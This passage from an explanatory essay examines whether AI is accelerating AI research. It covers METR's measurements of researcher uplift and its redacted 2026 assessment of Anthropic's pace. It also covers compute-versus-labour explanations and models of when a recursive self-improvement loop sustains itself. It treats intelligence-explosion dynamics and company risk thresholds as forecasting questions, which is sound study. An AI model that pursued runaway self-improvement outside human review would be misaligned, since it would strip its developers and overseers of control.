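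The third stage is the most speculative. Forethought's evidence that very fast doubling is possible comes from animals. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly, but nobody knows how to build machines that could both do this and make everything a modern economy needs. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill defend the possibility of weekly doublings. They also think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Binder's calculation suggests one reason: an economy that can build its own workers can keep growing without new ideas.

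### Materials, energy and testing

Raw materials seem unlikely to stop this growth early on. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's robot economy, so even large increases in its cost would make little difference. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown a few times. If countries also chose not to burn coal and gas, they would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and Binder estimates that output would then take closer to two years than one to double.

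Energy sets a limit in the very long run. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little power as a human body. That is about a billion times the number built so far. The nearer problem is how fast the electricity supply can grow. In Binder's model of the transition, the supply takes four years to double, because power stations need so much capital, and two more to double again. The model doesn't include delays like the wait for grid connections in Texas.

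Slow testing may be a bigger problem than either materials or energy, and neither growth estimate really accounts for it. A robot maker that wants to know whether a new joint will last 10,000 hours has to run it for nearly 14 months, or find a quicker test that it trusts. If the number of robots doubles every year, more than half of them will have been built after the test began by the time it ends. The maker must either wait for the result or risk putting the same fault in millions of machines. Simulation helps when engineers already understand how a part fails. Robots that work near people or handle dangerous materials will also need testing in real workplaces.

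Binder's calculation avoids some of this by assuming no new technology, so factories would just make more of what they can already make. But reliable general-purpose robots are a new technology, and the faster doublings in Forethought's forecast depend on continual improvements, each of which needs testing.

If robots can't do some of the work, Binder thinks people could fill the gap for a while. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task. Former accountants could probably learn to guide a robot around a building site, but not many could become surgeons within a year.

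Governments could refuse to allow any of this, but Binder expects that would only delay the explosion. If one country banned the robots, its rivals would grow richer and better armed. That seems right if a single permissive country can build the whole supply chain, but today's robots and chips depend on parts from many countries.

### Work that growth can't do without

Not every task has to be automated for the economy to keep growing. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides all work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing without limit, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. He suggests logistics, science, producing food and energy, and maintaining infrastructure as examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more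 of it. His examples include hospitality, literature, the work of judges and possibly academic economics.

Restrepo's model gives another reason why automatable work may not be automated. In the model, AI can in principle do everything, including physical work through machines, but each task uses computing power. Automating a task makes sense only if that computing power couldn't do something more valuable elsewhere. A novelist might keep working because replacing her would cost more than she earns.

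Bottleneck work doesn't escape automation in this way. If only people did it while everything else expanded, its value would rise until automating it was worth almost any cost. So Restrepo concludes that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too. Output then grows as fast as the supply of computing power. Wages don't fall to zero, and on average they end up higher than before AI, but they can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Labour's share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero.

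The conclusion is about the very long run, and Restrepo's figures suggest how long that could be. He puts the combined capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, the computers would match the brains in 13 to 23 years. Better software could shorten this a great deal, because an AI might need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

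## What speed-up has been measured

In 2025 METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen open-source developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

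The measured slowdown is now out of date because the tools are several generations old, and people who know a project very well probably have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured still matters, because much of the evidence about AI research comes from asking researchers how much AI helps them.

Kwa reports that METR later surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their own gain from AI at about twofold. METR couldn't check this with a new trial because too many developers now preferred to work with AI. If people hold back the tasks where AI helps them most, a trial will underestimate the benefit. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that the tools have improved, but it isn't very strong, since the developers in 2025 also thought AI was speeding them up.

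### From more code to faster progress

Measuring coding speed, even perfectly, isn't enough to tell how much faster AI is improving, because coding is only part of research and experiments also need chips. Researcher uplift, which is how many times as much a researcher gets done with AI help, is an intermediate step between coding speed and the pace of progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift strictly. An uplift of 4 means that a company would be as happy with its current AI tools as with technical staff who had no AI but worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding.

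Kwa estimated the uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in merged code. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that a line of code is still worth as much as it was. The Cobb-Douglas formula with equal exponents then gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Amdahl's law gave a speed-up of only 1.8 times for an engineer who codes eight times faster. It assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, so the engineer would spend most of the saved time on other work and produce only 1.8 times as much code. Even if coding were instant, code output could at most double. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, so either they have found uses for extra code that partly replace other work, or the extra lines are worth less.

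Kwa then varied σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work:

| σ | Implied coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers must be coding extremely fast to have merged so much, and they have a lot of time left for everything else. If it can, they now spend most of the day coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. This stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when code output rises about 7.4-fold. For a 30-fold rise, the uplift would depend heavily on σ.

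In a more realistic version, AI helps more with low-stakes code than with the code that matters most. If AI makes the less important half of the coding work 23 times faster and the more important half 2.8 times faster, the uplift is about 2.5. Across the cases Kwa finds plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7.

The weakest assumption is that all lines are equally valuable. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real rise in output is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. And people may spend more time coding than is useful because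 it has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He describes it as his own opinion and says others at METR dispute it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did. The true figure could also be higher, because the Cobb-Douglas answer rises from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI makes the other half of the work even 1.3 times faster.

To get from uplift to the pace of progress, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

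pace of AI R&D ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With the same compute, multiplying labour by an uplift of 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.83 makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5, which according to Kwa basically requires AI to have automated more than 90% of coding. Producing eight times as much code may therefore speed up progress less than twofold. The exponents are a judgement rather than a measurement, and the result is sensitive to them. The Gemini researcher's guess about compute implies an exponent of 0.3 on labour, and with that exponent an uplift of 2.83 would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

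### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

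*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's gains in training efficiency, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

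Scores for unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores for public models alone could support that view. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a method long used in exam design. The method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each test, using the values that best fit all the results, so models don't all have to take the same tests. According to an online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results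 link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then compares the slopes. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year after it, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. METR's main estimate is a ratio of this kind, with October 2025 as the dividing date:

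| Basis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for problems with the index.

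METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better guide. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

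The index also relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns progress on messier work may have been slower. This seriously limits the index as a measure of AI R&D, because agents do best where they have a score to improve, and Anthropic's progress may have sped up much more on gradable tasks than on research judgement.

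A doubling of the index's slope means that progress is twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

A new training method can nearly double the pace of AI progress even when AI systems are doing little of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of that earlier one.

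### How much credit AI gets

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the speed-up Greenblatt's formula gives for Kwa's uplift of 2.5.

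The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring because Kwa started from merged code and METR from test scores. But Kwa's estimate is for spring 2026 and covers only coding agents, and the formula connecting the two estimates is a guess.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't grow faster than before, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration. It also found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Staff said AI mostly assisted people and did little research entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

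The staff's own estimates are much larger. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

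Discounting the polls seems right, because an uplift of 12 would make progress almost four times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, about twice what the index shows. The 2025 trial is another reason for caution. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Redwood Research also thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were getting the fourfold uplift that the median employee had claimed in March.

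METR considered algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Its list did not include human review and direction. METR isn't confident in its conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding is about whether progress can continue, which it could do without continuing to accelerate. METR thinks there is a significant risk of continued acceleration too.

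Another reason METR's figure could be too high is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. As a forecast, the figure could instead be too low, because AI may automate more of the research and speed it up further.

### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the report's conclusions depended on it, which they do. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

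The redacted material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how close Anthropic is to running short of data or experiment compute, or learn what changed METR's mind during the assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The public can see the index results and overall conclusions, but not all the reasoning between them.

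Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work harder to check.

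Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, but seeing that evidence themselves might not settle the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers disagreed about some of them.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published several estimates during 2026, some of them in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models.

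| Date | Document | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview system card | "Well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Slightly below 2, possibly above it |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |

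These figures aren't directly comparable. The April statement covers only the speed-up that AI caused, so it excludes gains from extra compute. The Haiku figure and METR's 1.9 both measure how much faster index scores were rising, whatever the cause. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The public and private versions of the August report differ more in tone than in numbers. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic privately thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

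The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a threshold for risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When the evidence is this uncertain, which side of such a threshold a company is on can depend on the indicator it uses.

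McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stands against its safety policy.

### More chips as the explanation

The main challenge to METR's 80% figure is that Anthropic also has far more compute for research than it did a year ago. METR has publicly ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that is separate from the compute used for experiments. A laboratory with more compute for experiments can test more ideas whether or not AI helps.

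Greenblatt's formula shows how large the effect could be. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. If experiment compute triples and labour stays the same, the pace of research rises by a factor of

3^0.45 ≈ 1.64.

To reach 1.9, labour has to contribute a factor of only 1.9 ÷ 1.64, or about 1.16. Since labour has an exponent of 0.55, this takes 1.3 times as much effective labour. Hiring could supply some of that, which leaves even less for AI. On a log scale, where the two contributions add up, compute would explain 77% of the acceleration and labour 23%, nearly the reverse of METR's split.

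The dates strengthen the case for compute. The middle of METR's comparison period and the middle of the year after October 2025 are about 15 months apart, and at that rate compute would grow about fourfold in that time. With an exponent of 0.45, fourfold growth gives a speed-up of about 1.87 times, which is almost the entire measured speed-up.

But if compute triples every year and each tripling makes research 1.64 times as fast, progress should have been accelerating at that rate throughout 2024 and 2025. METR's estimate instead compares one steady rate before October 2025 with a faster one afterwards. The usual explanation for steady progress despite fast-growing inputs is that ideas get harder to find. In that case, experiment compute could explain a sudden acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

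Anthropic's spending figures can't show whether experiment compute grew faster in 2026 than in earlier years. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use at nearly three times the rate it spent on R&D compute in 2025. But the 2026 figure includes chips that run Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which belong on the labour side of the formula, and the two figures come from different sources.

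The public evidence is therefore stronger for METR's finding that progress sped up than for the 80% share. METR saw much more evidence than the public did, so its judgement deserves some weight. The split between causes matters because an acceleration that came mostly from extra chips would fade if Anthropic could no longer get them so quickly.

AI labour and compute also complement each other. In one of Kwa's examples, compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. AI alone doubles the pace of research, and the added compute multiplies it by another 2.5, so research goes about five times as fast as before. A company that counted only AI's contribution would report a twofold speed-up.

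### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is probably the amount of compute used for experiments, reported separately from training compute and from the inference compute that runs AI researchers. A laboratory could publish the growth rate of its experiment compute without revealing the total.

Another useful measure would be the number of improvements a laboratory finds per unit of experiment compute. This number should be higher than it otherwise would be if AI is helping the laboratory make better use of its chips. If the speed-up comes mainly from extra chips, the number should stay flat or fall as ideas get harder to find.

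| Measurement | Likely result if AI labour is the main cause | Likely result if extra chips are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of experiment compute | About as fast as before | Faster than before |
| Improvements found per unit of experiment compute | Rising | Flat or falling |
| Progress by a team with a fixed allowance of chips | Faster with each new model | Little changed |

An AI company could run the experiment in the last row by keeping a few teams' chip allowances constant for several months while giving them each new model as it is released. The teams would have to be large enough for their progress to be measurable, and the company would have to accept slower work from them while everyone else got more chips.

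Measuring researcher uplift needs different data, and Kwa suggests finding out how researchers now divide their time. In his model, σ is about 0.5 if they spend 17% of it coding and about 2 if they spend 83%. His estimate of uplift barely depends on σ, but forecasts do, because a low σ means that further gains in coding speed will soon stop helping. He also wants labs to measure the quality and value of code as well as the number of lines. A simple check would be to ask an independent programmer how much of a sample of merged code the company would miss if it were deleted.

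Developers may refuse to join randomised trials that require working without AI, but they would probably accept being randomly assigned either the newest model or the one before it. A series of such trials could track the gain from each generation. Multiplying those gains together might not give the total speed-up, because teams change how they work as the tools improve.

Progress on messy work needs a separate test. Shadow evaluations of unpublished research questions could provide one if researchers repeated them with each new model and used many more questions. If the index kept rising at twice its old rate while the grades for open-ended research stayed at 1 or 2 out of 6, Anthropic's speed-up would be real but limited to work that a computer can score.

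## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The pace could now level off, or it could keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next. A company's feedback loop is self-sustaining if AI's contribution keeps progress accelerating even when the company adds no staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Better AI adds research labour. But researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The feedback loop sustains itself only if research labour grows faster than the work needed for each improvement.

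Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI has fully automated AI research and the stock of chips is fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

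Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers write the next four and a half papers in just over a month. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and taken literally, the arithmetic gives infinitely efficient software after eight months.

### The condition for acceleration

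The returns to research, r, measure how quickly the work gets harder. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research that anyone has ever done makes software four times as efficient. In general,

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research)^r.

To double the efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. With research fully automated on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also doubles the workforce. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

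2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer. This table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| Doubling | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
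| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| Total | 300 | 150 | 73 |

Even with an r of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought thinks the best AI systems were improving roughly this fast in 2025 from software, better chips and higher spending combined. A slowing feedback loop could therefore still bring a year of very fast progress, at a time when AI can already do all AI research.

With an r of 3, any number of doublings would take less than 12 weeks in total. The doublings can't actually continue forever, because r has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that the chips allow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round includes a week of testing that nobody can shorten, growth may be faster than exponential but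 won't become infinite.

### Estimates of r

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a rough estimate of r. Across many kinds of algorithms, for example, efficiency on large problems typically improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though these programmers mostly weren't working on algorithms.

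Eth and Davidson also use estimates by Epoch AI, which counted the researchers in each field:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields to today's AI, and preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models. They then raise the estimate. Gains from fine-tuning, better tools and faster-running models come on top of those from better training and might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4.

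But the chip supply grew throughout the period these data cover, and researchers kept finding easy improvements at each new scale. Allowing for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. The adjustments in both directions are guesses, and the final range includes values above and below 1, so the historical record can't show whether a fully automated loop would accelerate.

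Cunningham and colleagues include both people and experiment compute in research effort. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes r almost exactly 1.

They also suggest why a fixed stock of chips might slow progress less than the historical record implies. Researchers may have found so many ideas that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, AI systems could look for ideas that get more from small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Nobody knows how productive this change of direction would be.

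### A loop that still includes people

The requirement that r exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce. For the period before then, Cunningham and colleagues diagram the loop with arrows. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements to the algorithms. Another arrow runs directly from current algorithms to new improvements, because what researchers already know affects how hard the next discovery is.

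Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a path, and the totals for separate paths add up. The loop is self-sustaining if

d + (a × c) > 1,

where d is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of new improvements, a is their effect on AI capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements.

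Suppose d is 0.4, a is 0.8 and c is 0.5. If algorithms get 1% better, new improvements arrive 0.8% faster. That is less than 1%, so progress slows in percentage terms. If AI contributed more and c were 0.9, improvements would arrive 1.12% faster and progress would accelerate.

People, experiment compute and inference compute help produce new improvements. They don't appear in the condition, but a shortage of any one lowers c. A smarter model adds little if its proposals have to wait for people to judge them or for chips to test them, or if the company can afford to run only a few copies. Data and training compute help turn better algorithms into capability, so a shortage of either lowers a.

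If a more capable model earns more money, the company can also buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an extra set of loops, which could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. They expect these loops to be slower than the software loop.

### How a bottleneck weakens the loop

In a feedback loop, a shortage of compute can end the acceleration long before research reaches the ceiling set by the CES formula.

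Suppose r is 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range before they allowed for fixed chips, and labour and compute have equal weights and a ρ of −0.4. Research speed then has a ceiling of 5.7 times its starting pace. The loop accelerates while r times the elasticity of research effort to labour is above 1. This product starts at 2, because the elasticity starts at 0.5, but the elasticity falls as labour grows. When labour has grown 16-fold, the elasticity is 0.25 and the product is 1. The acceleration ends there, with research going 2.8 times as fast as at the start, about half the ceiling. If the first doubling of software takes 30 days, the fifth takes about 22, but the tenth takes about 31. With an r of 2, the product would start at exactly 1 and then fall, so the loop would never accelerate.

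This example assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it did, as Davidson argues, the supply of experiments would grow along with the labour and the loop would weaken less.

The loop can also weaken because AI is better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation in training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1% more efficient makes the whole about 0.5% more efficient. Once AI has made the process ten times as efficient, it accounts for only 9% of the remaining computation, and another 1% improvement makes the whole only 0.09% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that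 already gets half of the possible performance from a chip can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

METR (2026) found signs of this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR calls the budget at which people become better value than the agent its "expenditure horizon". The agent's results come from a single run on an unusually well-studied problem, so they are weak evidence about research in general. But if more capable agents keep finding improvements for longer, the feedback loop is getting stronger.

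### Losses in each round

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but he expects some loss in each round. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that a runaway loop needs models that keep producing better models, gains that grow each time, and no added friction. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

One source of friction is that AI agents can automate only a narrow range of research. They are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers combine many ideas and watch many measures at once. Lambert was a doctoral student during a wave of excitement about AutoML, which tried to automate model design, but he says it never changed his job.

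He also expects each additional agent to add less than the one before. Directing three or four agents makes a researcher much more productive, and some researchers can get more out of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. However good the models get, people will still decide who receives billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He expects that progress, in hindsight, will look more linear than exponential.

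Losses alone don't stop a loop, though. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues use, but with a separate term for what gets lost:

s × g ÷ h > 1.

Here g is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, s is the share of that effect that survives testing, review and deployment, and h is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If g is twice h, the loop can lose almost half of each gain and still amplify itself. If g is only 1.2 times h, losing a fifth of each gain stops the loop from amplifying itself. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but his conclusion depends on how large they are compared with the gains, and he doesn't measure either.

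Burtsev's condition also allows for people in the loop. If a company reviews AI's contributions efficiently and uses them, s can be high even though no agent works alone. Companies can also strengthen each other's loops. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop strength of 0.7, and each gains 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined loop strength is 1.1, which is enough. A calculation for one company may therefore underestimate the loop across the industry.

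Lambert's point about large numbers of agents is harder to answer. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers helps by the same proportion however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some changes before they could design the next ones. A field can use only so much research effort at any moment, and raising that limit takes better tools for dividing and combining the work.

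If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, an r above 1 is still enough for an explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower. If they improve slowly enough, growth is faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating. In Trammell's model, a historical r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT contest for a fixed time, to see at what size extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

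### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They rearranged their condition into three factors:

r × e × a > 1.

Here e is how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, set r to 1, and estimated from published models that a is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of training raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

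Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period between the two models and, as Anthropic's staff had claimed, made them four times as productive by the end. This implies a 9% productivity gain per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. They think it is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

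The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he calculates that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With more cautious inputs, the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar range. In this table, a strength of 1 is the threshold.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop | Increase needed |
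|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, all of it counted as research effort | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, counted the same way | 0.37 | 2.7 times |
| 2.5-fold uplift, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour | 0.20 | 4.9 times |
| 2.5-fold uplift, with an exponent of 0.3 on labour | 0.11 | 9 times |
| Fourfold uplift, with software efficiency growing tenfold a year | 1.2 | none |

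The exponents account for research also needing compute. The last row uses a recent estimate of progress in all AI software, while the others assume threefold growth. That estimate is probably too favourable, because tenfold growth in software efficiency, together with the usual growth in training compute, should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, yet Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Even so, the strength of the loop varies several-fold across plausible inputs.

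Naam's other evidence comes from OpenAI's research tasks. The company's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their unaided success rate was down to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year. Based on the models' index scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours, though he acknowledges that the index uses different tasks. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

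This is good evidence that full automation was not close in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback loop is, because an agent that needs one correction during a four-hour task fails Naam's test but may still save most of the four hours.

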